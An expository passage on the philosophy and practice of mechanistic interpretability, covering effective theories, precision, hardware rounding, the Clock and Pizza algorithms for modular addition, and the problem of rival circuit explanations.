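The philosopher Stephen Stich, in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, replied that if Smolensky is right, symbolic theories are simply false, just as classical mechanics is false despite its many virtues. Stich then argued that mental symbols do not exist, any more than caloric, the fluid scientists once identified with heat.

Stich accepted that a failed theory can still be about real things. Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move, but the planets exist. Stich thought symbols were more like caloric than like planets, because nothing in a network closely resembles them. Teaching a network a new fact adjusts weights throughout it, so he expected that usually no identifiable group of units would stand for a particular concept.

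Some interpretability results count against this expectation. For example, swapping Claude 3.5 Haiku's Texas features for California ones changed its answer to match, so training may adjust weights everywhere and still produce parts that researchers can find and exchange. The heads in the indirect object identification circuit are therefore more like Ptolemy's planets than like caloric. Stich's other point still applies, because the three-step algorithm is strictly false of GPT-2 small.

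In another reply, the psychologist Gregory Stone defended the use of several levels at once, with an experiment in which people shifted their attention to a rapid stream of digits and reported the first four they saw. They tended to get the order wrong. Psychologists described the results in three ways:

- They gave each digit a score for how early it seemed to appear. The scores fitted the data very well but required many separate numbers and did not explain the order.
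- They treated attention as a gate that opens slowly and lets the earliest digits through only weakly. This explained the scores more simply, but only for this type of task.
- They related the gate to a general model of short-term memory, which also covers other tasks.

Stone concluded that each level contributed something and that the choice of levels is mainly pragmatic. This is a good reason to keep an approximate description even when a more exact one is available, but it doesn't show whether a system really runs a particular algorithm. The scores in the first description were useful without specifying a mechanism, whereas attributing an algorithm to a circuit means assigning steps to particular parts of the network.

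### What protects a trained network's algorithm

A trained network resembles a gas in that nobody designed its higher level, but it also has some of the protections that engineers give computers. On a typical prompt, GPT-2 small's logit difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, so changing that difference by 0.46 won't make the wrong name more probable. The model also has backup heads, which provide redundancy.

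However, these protect the network's output, not the steps of the algorithm researchers attribute to it. A logic gate, by contrast, turns a weak 1 back into a strong 1 before passing it on. Nobody has shown that GPT-2 small similarly turns a partly suppressed name into a deleted one before the next step, and training rewards only its outputs.

We also cannot expect errors to cancel as they do in a gas. Smolensky imagines a physicist who has to predict the paths of 20 particular particles in a gas of 10,000, all with different masses and with different forces between them. The physicist would probably assume equal masses and random interactions, and calculate an average. Such averages are of little use for a circuit of 26 heads with different jobs. Researchers have to find out separately for each network whether such an algorithm holds, and how closely.

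### Effective theories and separation of scales

In physics, an effective theory describes a system at a chosen scale and omits details whose effects at that scale are small enough to ignore. A good effective theory also comes with a limit on the resulting error.

Suppose an asteroid consists of two equal lumps, each at a distance a from its centre. A spacecraft is at a distance r from the centre, in line with both lumps. We can treat the asteroid as a single point with the same total mass. The true gravitational pull is larger than this predicts by a factor of

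1 + 3(a/r)² + 5(a/r)⁴ + …

The error is about 3 percent at r = 10a and about 0.03 percent at r = 100a. Two lumps in line with the spacecraft are the worst case, so these limits hold for any distribution of mass within a distance a of the centre of mass. To use the approximation, we need to know only that a/r is small and how fast the error shrinks with it.

Physicists speak of a separation of scales when fine details can vary in this way without noticeably affecting what happens at a larger scale. To find out which details matter, they use a family of methods called renormalization. They average over the finest details, adjust the remaining description to compensate, and repeat. If a detail's influence halves at each step, it falls to about a thousandth of its original size after ten steps, so they can drop it. They have to keep a detail whose influence grows by 10 percent at each step, because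 after ten steps that influence is about 2.6 times as large.

Nobody has yet found a ratio that serves the same purpose for circuits as a/r. The number of heads doesn't work, because adding heads can move a circuit's score further from the full network's, as the naive 13-head circuit showed.

### Vaintrob on precision

Vaintrob (2025) argues in *Dmitry's Koan* that we can interpret a neural network only to a certain precision. He illustrates this with two extremes he considers silly.

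A table of common sequences of three or four tokens would be an extremely imprecise explanation of a large language model. Vaintrob says such a table accounts for most of the improvement in loss between an untrained network and a state-of-the-art model. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token.) If the untrained network has a loss of 10.8, the table 5 and the trained model 2.5, the table recovers 5.8 of the 8.3 points, or 70 percent. But a loss of 5 is equivalent to guessing among about 148 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 2.5 among about 12. Such tables predict text worse than GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018, so an explanation can recover a large share of the loss and still be very poor.

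The strictest standard of precision would require an interpretation to explain all the noise the network picked up in training. Vaintrob points out that the training data contain errors and are only a sample, that training involves random choices, and that many networks can only approximate a smooth curve with straight pieces. He would be suspicious of an interpretation that made no allowance for imprecision.

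Explaining everything useful to the network would also be too demanding. A network can use spare capacity to memorise individual training examples, which lowers its loss slightly each time, and nobody wants a separate explanation for each one. Counting only what helps on new text wouldn't exclude all of this memorisation, because a line from an obscure story that fans have posted dozens of times may occur in both the training text and the test text. Researchers therefore have to decide how general a mechanism must be to be worth explaining.

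### Degrading a network to isolate a mechanism

Vaintrob proposes adjusting the precision by making the network itself worse:

1. Choose a loss somewhat higher than the trained network's.
2. Pick at random from the settings of the weights that have this loss and are close to the trained ones. An existing algorithm does this approximately, by combining ordinary training steps with random noise.
3. Repeat the interpretability experiment on the degraded network.

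He expects this to damage early the mechanisms that take a lot of information to specify and do little to reduce the loss. Suppose one mechanism takes 50 bits to specify and lowers the loss by 0.5, while a memorised quotation takes 100 bits and lowers it by 0.0001. The first lowers the loss 10,000 times as much per bit, so it should survive much longer than the quotation.

Vaintrob compares this with studying hydrogen atoms by heating hydrogen gas until its molecules break apart. Researchers would degrade a network as far as they could without breaking the mechanism they want to study. In the best case, a description of that mechanism would account for everything the degraded network can still do, with no error left at that precision.

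The result would apply directly only to the degraded network. To draw conclusions about the original, researchers would have to show that the mechanism works the same way in both, for example by making the same interventions on each. Different random samples might also damage different mechanisms. Vaintrob suggests the procedure but reports no trials of it on a circuit.

He also doubts that scales separate as cleanly in networks as in physics. Removing the electron from a hydrogen atom takes 13.6 electronvolts, while splitting the nucleus of heavy hydrogen takes about 2.2 million. Physicists can therefore break up atoms over a wide range of temperatures without affecting nuclei. Vaintrob expects no such gaps between most mechanisms in a network, so degrading the network would usually weaken the unwanted mechanisms without removing them. He thinks simple circuits might be an exception. He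 is also unsure whether loss is the best measure of precision.

### The programme for scale-aware interpretability

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose adapting renormalization to neural networks. They want a method that takes a network's features, a scale, and a behaviour to preserve within a given tolerance. It should return a smaller set of features, ranked by importance, and a limit on how much the discarded features can affect the behaviour.

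The limit would guarantee more than a faithfulness score does. If no change to the discarded parts could shift the logit difference by more than 0.5, no such change could reverse the model's answer on any prompt where it preferred the right name by more than 0.5. The circuit for indirect object identification has no such guarantee, because its gap of 0.46 is only an average for one kind of replacement.

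The main difficulty is choosing the scale. In physics it is usually a length or an energy, but a network has no obvious equivalent. Greenspan and colleagues consider several candidates, including the length of text over which a pattern extends and how much activity varies in different directions. The size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary also affects the level of detail, since a larger dictionary may split a single feature for scientists into separate ones for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Greenspan and colleagues suspect that the right scale, if there is one, combines several of these.

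They also describe how the method could fail. The scale might not match how the network organises information, or the cutoff might be in the wrong place. The most worrying case is what physicists call a dangerously irrelevant feature, which seems less and less important as the description gets coarser but still decisively affects large-scale behaviour. A mechanism that is almost always inactive might have a similar effect in a language model.

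So far, the programme is mostly plans. Greenspan and colleagues leave its two main products, a toy model of renormalization in networks and a general tool for real ones, to future work. They point to some early progress, including theoretical work on renormalization in deep networks, a proposed way of identifying features, and software for generating data with a known hierarchy. They expect strict separation of scales to hold first in toy models and under restricted conditions, and warn that guarantees may weaken in more realistic settings.

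### Rounding in the hardware

The usual alternative to an inexact algorithm is the full description of a network in terms of its weights and tensors (the arrays of numbers it multiplies and adds). But if that description uses ordinary arithmetic, it isn't exactly true of the hardware either. Accelerators, the chips that run large networks, round numbers to save time and memory. One common format, bfloat16, keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it has room only for even numbers, and the standard rule rounds 257 down to 256. The result of a sum can then depend on the order of the additions:

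(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

Chips often store running totals in a more precise format, which makes these differences much smaller but doesn't eliminate them. Chips also divide long sums among many processors, and the order of addition may change with the number of prompts they handle at once. The same network can therefore give slightly different logits for the same prompt. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of its answer may then differ too.

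Smolensky regarded even a connectionist network as a continuous system whose equations a digital computer only approximates when it simulates the network in discrete time steps.

The argument from inexactness leads to an absurd conclusion when applied to the network itself. Its first premise is then that if a machine runs a network, the network's equations should predict what the machine does. Because of rounding, they predict it only partly. If "predicts" means "predicts without exception", it follows that hardly any chip has ever run the network loaded onto it, so we should reject the premise on that reading.

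If the description also included the rounding rules and the order of every addition, it would predict the machine exactly, apart from hardware faults. The same weights would then count as a different network on a different chip, or even on the same chip when it handled more prompts at once. Researchers who study GPT-2 small don't use the name that way. They treat small numerical differences as variations in how a machine carries out the same computation.

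The three-step algorithm is still a less reliable description than the equations. Rounding a number to bfloat16 changes it by less than 0.4 percent, unless the number is too large or too small for the format. Engineers know what causes this error and can reduce it to less than one part in 16 million by using a 32-bit format. The algorithm's errors have no comparable limit, and on some prompts it gives no answer at all. Someone defending the algorithm doesn't have to show that it predicts perfectly, but does have to say where it fails and by how much.

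## Modular addition: a small network whose algorithm is nearly known

For one small network, researchers can say fairly precisely where the algorithm they attribute to it fails and by how much. The network does modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock the modulus is 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add with a modulus of 113 and worked out from its weights how it does so. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, so after training the network on 30 percent of them, the researchers could test it on all the others.

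### Addition as rotation

The algorithm arranges the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, so that adding two numbers means adding two angles. The network represents each point by two coordinates, the cosine and the sine of its angle. Two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

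In addition modulo 5, for example, 3 + 4 equals 2. The numbers 0 to 4 are spaced 72 degrees apart on a circle, so 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288.

1. Convert the inputs to coordinates. 3 becomes (−0.809, −0.588) and 4 becomes (0.309, −0.951).
2. Combine them with the identities. The cosine is (−0.809 × 0.309) − (−0.588 × −0.951) = −0.809, and the sine works out as 0.588. The point (−0.809, 0.588) is at 144 degrees, which is where 2 belongs.
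3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this point. The scores for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are −0.809, 0.309, 1, 0.309 and −0.809, so 2 wins.

With 113 numbers, one circle is not enough. Neighbouring numbers are only about 3 degrees apart, so the answer next to the right one would score 0.998. The network therefore uses several circles with different frequencies. At frequency k, adding 1 moves a point k/113 of the way round. The main network of Nanda and colleagues uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and its logit for a possible answer c is roughly a weighted sum of five waves:

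cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Each wave also comes close to its peak at some wrong answers, but these answers differ from wave to wave. The table shows the scores if all five waves have equal weight.

| Distance from right answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
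| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The total of 2.59 is the highest for any wrong answer, so the right answer wins by at least 2.41.

### How well the formula fits

With one fitted weight for each frequency, the formula explains 95 percent of the variance in the network's 1.4 million logits (one for each pairing of a question with a possible answer). Inside the network, Nanda and colleagues found ten directions in the MLP block's activity, two for each frequency, that carry the cosine and sine of the summed angle. The trigonometric formulas explain 93 to 98 percent of the variance along each direction. Of the block's 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a formula made of sines and cosines at a single frequency.

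They then altered the network and measured its loss on questions it had not been trained on. A loss of 0 is perfect, and guessing among 113 numbers gives 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the logits with the fitted formula | 0.47 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.72 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP activity | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
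| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing the part of the network's logits that the formula leaves out improves its performance. The same was true of four more networks, which were trained from different random starting points and learned different frequencies.

This supports the view that the remainder is noise. If the remainder contained a mechanism the network needed for some questions, removing it should have raised the loss on those questions. The test on the logits also avoids a common problem with ablation, because the change could not disrupt any later component.

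But the improvement is tiny in absolute terms. A loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ already means the right answer gets a probability of about 0.9999998, so the test can hardly detect a mechanism that makes only a small difference. A lower loss also doesn't show that the remainder lacks structure. Removing the negative name movers from GPT-2 small would improve its score too, although they have a definite role.

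The network's training history gives another reason for caution. Networks trained on this task first memorise the training questions and only much later become able to answer new ones, which is called grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the circuit for adding angles forms gradually in between. During this period, removing everything outside the key frequencies already improves the answers to new questions. But this also removes the memorised answers, which are a second mechanism and look like noise only on questions the network hasn't memorised. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, later removes most of them.

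*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes grokking as the setting where researchers have most fully demonstrated such measures of a circuit's progress.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that similar networks can add in a different way. They called the algorithm above the Clock and the new one the Pizza. The Pizza also starts by putting the numbers on a circle, but then averages the two points to get a point inside the circle.

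For 3 + 4 with a modulus of 5, the average is (−0.25, −0.77). This point is at 252 degrees, halfway between 216 and 288. Doubling the angle gives 504 degrees, which is the same as 144, so the answer is again 2. However, the average is only 0.81 from the centre, and in the Pizza this distance multiplies every score. For 1 + 3 the distance is just 0.31. The two formulas for the logits, with w standing for 2πk divided by the modulus, are:

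Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The Pizza algorithm works poorly when two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their average is then close to the centre whatever their sum. Its advantage is that it needs only absolute values, which an MLP block can easily compute, rather than multiplication of the inputs.

Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention weights they had fixed, both with a modulus of 59. They used three tests to tell the algorithms apart:

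- The Pizza adds its inputs' coordinates, so a small change to either input should affect a logit in the same way. In the Clock, which multiplies them, the effects generally differ. On a scale where 100 percent means identical effects, the fixed-attention network scored 99 percent and the standard one 33 percent.
- Only in the Pizza should the right answer's logit depend on the distance between the inputs. A measure of how little it depends on this distance gave 0.17 for the fixed-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one.
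- Zhong and colleagues also kept one circle at a time in the fixed-attention network and compared its logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance and the Clock formula about 75 percent.

The fixed-attention network was 33 percent accurate with one circle and 91 percent accurate with three. Pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another, so several imperfect copies of the Pizza correct each other's errors.

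When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between these two extremes, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. They suggest that some networks in between use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

The Pizza also shows that an ablation could lower a network's loss while making it a worse guide to the original algorithm. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the parts of the neurons' activity that depend on the sum a + b, the loss fell by 77 percent. If we apply the same filter to the logits of a pure Pizza, the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| becomes its average over all pairs, about 0.64. This removes the Pizza's weakness and would probably lower the loss, but it also turns the Pizza formula into a scaled-down Clock formula.

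### How the neurons double an angle

Neither Nanda and colleagues nor Zhong and colleagues explained how the MLP block does its part of the calculation. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains this for networks with fixed attention, where the block has to double the angle of the average.

They found that each neuron mostly handles one frequency and has its own angle, φ. The neuron responds according to how close the average's angle is to φ. It then adds a wave to the logits that is shifted by twice φ. Taken together, the neurons' angles cover the whole circle. If there were infinitely many neurons, evenly spread, their total contribution would be an integral, or area under a curve, with a simple value:

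∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The integral runs once around the circle and gives the wave that peaks at the right answer. A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the integral by adding up rectangles, one per neuron.

The approximation is more accurate with more rectangles. Suppose a, b and c are all 0 and the neurons are evenly spaced, with one at the peak of the curve. The sum is 18 percent too large with 8 neurons, 4 percent with 16 and 1 percent with 32. In a trained network, the neurons are unevenly spaced. Yip and colleagues measured average errors of 3 to 5 percent for the four frequencies in their main network.

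They also used the compact-proof approach to prove upper bounds on the error without running the block on every input. These bounds ranged from 48 to 70 percent, far above the real errors, again because the proof can't fully account for errors that cancel out.

Yip and colleagues trained another 150 networks to see how general the explanation was. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies. For 82 percent of the frequencies in these 100 networks, the measured errors were below 10 percent.

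It also solved a puzzle. The main network's neurons seemed to be running the Pizza, yet the Clock formula explained 98 percent of the variance in its logits and the Pizza formula only 86 percent. The cause was a small second wave in each neuron, usually at twice the main frequency. For most neurons, the main frequency explained more than 96 percent of the variance in the input, so it would have been easy to dismiss the rest as noise. But the second waves add this to the logits, up to a constant:

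−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c))

When two numbers are nearly opposite, cos(w(a − b)) is close to −1, so this term strengthens the right answer exactly where the Pizza is weakest. Zhong and colleagues had found circles that follow the same formula, but these seemed to have little effect on their network's final answer. They suggested that the circles had helped early in training and later lost most of their influence. The same small component can therefore play different roles in different networks.

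### Approximate descriptions and approximate algorithms

A formula and a network may not match because the formula describes the network's algorithm inexactly, or because the algorithm is itself an approximation. If a program calculates a tax of exactly 17.5 percent, then "it adds about a sixth" is an inexact description of an exact algorithm. If a program finds the circumference of a circle by multiplying the diameter by 3.14, then "it multiplies the diameter by 3.14" is an exact description of an algorithm that approximates.

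Describing the MLP block as computing cos(w(a + b − c)) is wrong by a few percent. Much of that error is expected if we describe the block as estimating an integral with a limited number of rectangles, because such an estimate differs slightly from the true area. We can get the positions and sizes of the rectangles from the weights and use them to predict how large the error will be for each input, so we can test this explanation.

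The description is also still somewhat inexact. The output shifts are only approximately twice the input angles, and the description left out the second waves until a separate discovery.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, give an exact formula for an algorithm of this approximate kind. They studied networks without attention, mostly with a modulus of 23. Each neuron's output contains the right wave plus unwanted terms, and most of these cancel when the neurons' angles are evenly spread. Up to a positive scale factor, the logit for each answer is then:

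- 10.5 for the right answer
- 4.75 for twice either input
- −1 for every other answer

For 3 + 8, the output peaks at 10.5 for the right answer, 11, and at 4.75 for both 6 and 16. If the inputs are equal, the three peaks coincide. He and colleagues call the output a "flawed indicator function" because an ideal one would have a single peak. The algorithm itself produces the false peaks, so they are not errors in the account of it. They never change the answer, and training can make them negligible by increasing the scale factor.

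The formula is exact only for an idealized network. He and colleagues assume that every frequency has the same number of neurons, that the neurons are equally strong and that their angles balance perfectly. They also replace ReLU with squaring. This last change appears harmless, since a trained network kept 100 percent accuracy when they replaced its ReLU with squaring or absolute value. Both functions share a symmetric part with ReLU. With functions that lack this part, such as cubing, accuracy dropped to about 4 percent, no better than guessing.

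### One algorithm or several?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one more abstract procedure rather than different algorithms. They compare this procedure to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, according to which remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

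The networks do something similar but less exact. Each frequency narrows the answer down to numbers that lie close together on its circle, and several frequencies together make one answer stand out clearly. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicts. With a modulus of 66, where some frequencies give exact remainders, networks learned those frequencies more often.

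McCracken and colleagues also found that a sum of two waves, one for each input, fits neurons in the first layer very well. In most of the networks they tested, they could replace the neurons with such fits without losing accuracy. This corrects a detail in the account by Nanda and colleagues, who described most neurons with more complicated formulas that contain products of the two inputs' sines and cosines.

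In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, and trained 703 more of each type. In both the supposed Clock and the supposed Pizza, the input to the MLP neurons formed the same filled disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle. They conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, doesn't occur naturally.

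Their own measurements are more mixed. They compared standard and fixed-attention networks using a statistic that is zero when the two sets have identical distributions. It was only about 0.03 for the inputs that activate neurons most strongly, but about 0.77 for the test of whether both inputs affect the logits alike. They stress that this test doesn't always tell individual networks apart, but a difference that large is hard to dismiss. They also report that some neurons in the standard networks respond directly to the sum of the inputs, as the Clock requires.

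The results are compatible if the claims concern different levels of detail. McCracken and colleagues give the analogy of two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently. Whether we call them one algorithm depends on whether storage is part of the description. The Clock and the Pizza give the same answers but differ in how they predict the logits will vary with the distance between the inputs. Someone who includes those predictions in the description has to treat the two algorithms as different, even if many trained networks fall between them.

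### Implementation, idealization and real pattern

Under the exact definition of implementation, the network of Nanda and colleagues doesn't run the Clock, because the formula's values differ from the network's. But a tolerance for error needn't be arbitrary, because the algorithm determines how much error is harmless, much as a logic gate's voltage limits do. With five equally weighted waves, the right answer's logit exceeds every other by at least 2.41, so errors of less than 1.2 in each logit can't change the answer. The 95 percent fit doesn't establish that every error stays within such a limit, but there are so few possible inputs that researchers can check them all.

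Any correct method of addition would pass that check, because it tests only the answers. The evidence for this particular method comes from inside the network, and Nanda and colleagues obtained it mainly by fitting formulas and removing or replacing activity. An interchange intervention would be a stricter test. Researchers would copy the activity along the two directions for one frequency from another question's run, and the algorithm implies a specific change in every logit.

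The idealization reply is much stronger here than for the indirect object identification circuit. The integral describes an imaginary network with infinitely many neurons, and researchers know how the real network differs from it. The error shrinks as the neurons' angles get closer together, so their spacing plays the role that a/r played for the asteroid. Researchers can also correct the idealization in steps, first by adding the second waves and then by using the actual rectangles.

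The formula is a real pattern in Dennett's sense. If its errors are roughly bell-shaped, explaining 95 percent of the variance saves about 2.2 bits per logit, or 3 million bits over the whole table of logits, while stating five frequencies and five weights takes at most a few hundred bits. The pattern is also projectible, since it holds on questions the network wasn't trained on, and other networks show the same kind of pattern with different frequencies.

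Compression is less helpful for choosing between the Clock and the Pizza. In Yip and colleagues' main network, the Clock formula leaves 2 percent of the variance unexplained and the Pizza formula leaves 14 percent, so by the same calculation the Clock saves about 290,000 more bits. Anyone trying only to compress the logits would choose the Clock, although most of the neurons' activity follows the Pizza. The better description combines the Pizza with its correction, which researchers found by looking at the neurons.

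### Why this network may be unrepresentative

Networks trained on modular addition are unusually easy to interpret. Mathematicians already knew that sines and cosines suit arithmetic on a circle, so researchers could recognise these functions when they found them in a network. Nobody has a comparable theory of how to write a paragraph or judge an argument. Modular addition also has a finite set of questions, each with one right answer, whereas a language model can receive practically unlimited inputs, many with no single right continuation.

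The training was also unusual. Nanda and colleagues continued it long after the network had memorised its examples, and they used strong weight decay, which removed much of what the addition circuit didn't need. All the network's neurons were available for one task. In a large model, the same components may serve many tasks, so activity that looks like noise when studying one task may be a mechanism for another.

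Even among networks trained only to add, those with clearly circular representations are a minority in some experiments. Zhong and colleagues found such representations, by their strict criterion, in 34 percent of their one-layer transformers and in between 6 and 12 percent of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, but the researchers left a detailed analysis of these networks to later work.

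Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a lot of manual effort and that larger models use more circuits for harder tasks. Nanda was asked on the podcast AXRP how far findings about one-layer transformers would carry over to much larger models, and he called it an empirical question on which there was little data. His best example of a finding that does carry over was the induction head, which he and his colleagues first found in two-layer models and later in every transformer they examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. This suggests that a component can recur at larger scales, but it doesn't show that a whole algorithm will stay as easy to isolate as addition on a circle.

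## Rival circuits and the case for calling them summaries

Calling an inexact circuit close to a network's algorithm assumes that the network has only one algorithm. For modular addition there are only a few candidates, mainly the Clock and the Pizza. But Méloux and colleagues systematically searched even smaller networks and found that a single network could have thousands of rival explanations, all with perfect scores.

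### Counting explanations of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues borrowed the idea of identifiability from statistics. A quantity is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions leave only one possible value for it. By analogy, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen criteria.

Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. They looked for explanations built from logic gates, in which every intermediate value is 0 or 1. Two such algorithms for inputs a and b are:

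- (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
- (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

Some researchers first find a circuit and then interpret it. To imitate this approach, Méloux and colleagues deleted neurons and connections from a network in every possible combination and ran what remained as a separate network. In 85 cases, the remaining circuit still got every answer right. They then looked for logic gates that fitted the activity of each neuron in these circuits and found an average of 536 complete interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

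A neuron can fit several gates because researchers have to decide which levels of activity count as a 1. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if the cutoff is 0.3 and AND if it is 0.7.

Other researchers start with an algorithm and search the network for its variables. Méloux and colleagues tried this with two algorithms for XOR, accepting only perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Both algorithms passed, and there were 159 ways of mapping them onto the neurons.

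As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, at least up to four gates, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. Language models do many tasks at once, so they might have fewer rival interpretations than these results suggest. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers alone.

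These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in which neurons run the same algorithm. Both could be right if the network carries the same value in two places, as GPT-2 small's name movers and backup heads can both copy a name. The OR and AND readings of one neuron also both follow from its activity rising with the number of 1s.

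Still, both formulas for XOR get a perfect score, so the score is no reason to say that the network uses one and not the other. Choosing the sparsest circuit didn't narrow the candidates to one either. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

### Mappings that fit any network

The choice of mapping can create rivals too. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. Their proof makes fairly mild assumptions, mainly that different inputs always produce different activity in each layer, and that every possible output can result from some pattern of activity in each layer.

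In rough terms, the activity differs for every input, so it determines which input the network received. A flexible enough mapping can therefore calculate the algorithm's variables from the activity, even if the network never calculates them. After a swap, the mapping has to convert the altered variables back into activity. It can assign them whatever activity makes the network give the answer that the algorithm predicts, so the mapping performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

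The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but the experiments also included networks that don't. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested Pythia models, a family of open language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on indirect object identification. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. They used a neural network as the mapping.

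With an eight-layer mapping, interchange intervention accuracy was nearly perfect throughout the training of the largest model, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The score was also perfect for models of every size with random weights. These models can't do the task, so they clearly don't run the algorithm.

A linear mapping gave more believable results. Its accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own ability and approached perfection only at the end of training. There is growing evidence, however, that networks store some information non-linearly, so the obvious remedy of allowing only linear mappings could miss some of what a network stores. Sutter, Minder and colleagues know of no principled way to trade a mapping's accuracy against its complexity, and recommend deciding case by case. Researchers had the same dispute about probes (small classifiers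 trained to read a property from a network's activity) and never settled it.

### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed that linear mappings can also be misleading. Their first example is a rule that no English speaker follows, in which "is" comes after a masculine subject and "are" after a feminine one, as in "The woman next to the counter are".

A small calculation shows how a model could seem to follow this rule. Suppose it stores the subject's gender along one direction, at −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". It stores grammatical number along another, where values below 0 lead to "is" and values above 0 lead to "are". Both subjects are singular, so both have the value −0.5 for number.

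Suppose a search picks the line halfway between these two directions. The prompts differ by 2 in gender and not at all in number, so copying the value along this line from the "woman" prompt into the "man" prompt adds 1 to each coordinate. The value for number rises to 0.5, and the model continues with "are". The swap makes gender appear to control the verb, even though the model never uses gender to choose it.

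Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. It pairs a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. They found one for the gender rule in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. The usual search, which only rotates the activity space, had a limited effect there, while a slightly more flexible linear search, which can also stretch and skew two of the rotated coordinates, had a strong effect. They also prove that rotations alone can produce parasite features, though under stricter conditions.

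Their other main example is a plausible hypothesis, unlike the gender rule, which nobody would seriously propose. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99 percent of two-digit sums right, and it might have a variable for carrying a 1. If so, copying its value from 18 + 11 = 29, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 = 91, which has one, should change 91 to 81. The usual search had not found such a variable, but the more flexible one apparently did.

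They then moved prompts to points throughout the two-dimensional space the search had selected. One diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one, but the answer changed along the other diagonal. When they repeated the procedure for subject-verb agreement in number, the prompts were already in the regions that produce the matching verb, as we would expect of a variable the model uses.

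The model may still have a carry variable, perhaps stored non-linearly. But a high score on swaps, even with a linear mapping, doesn't show that researchers have found it.

### How tolerance adds rivals

Every explanation Méloux and colleagues counted had zero error. An explanation with no error also passes any looser test, so tolerating error can only add to the list. In the pair-matching task with 0s and 1s, tolerating one disagreement in 16 allows 17 tables of outputs, tolerating two allows 137, and tolerating three allows 697.

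Two algorithms that pass may also differ more from each other than either does from the network. If each mispredicts 10 percent of swaps, they can disagree on up to 20 percent.

A stricter cutoff doesn't always select the better explanation. In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, requiring a formula to explain 90 percent of the variance in the logits would rule out the Pizza and keep the Clock, although most of the neurons' activity follows the Pizza.

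### Does each network have one true explanation?

By contrast, Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a trained network contains a unique "ur-explanation", an idealised account of how it computes its outputs using the structures it has learned. If they are right, a circuit can be near to or far from that explanation, and rival circuits show only that current tests are too weak.

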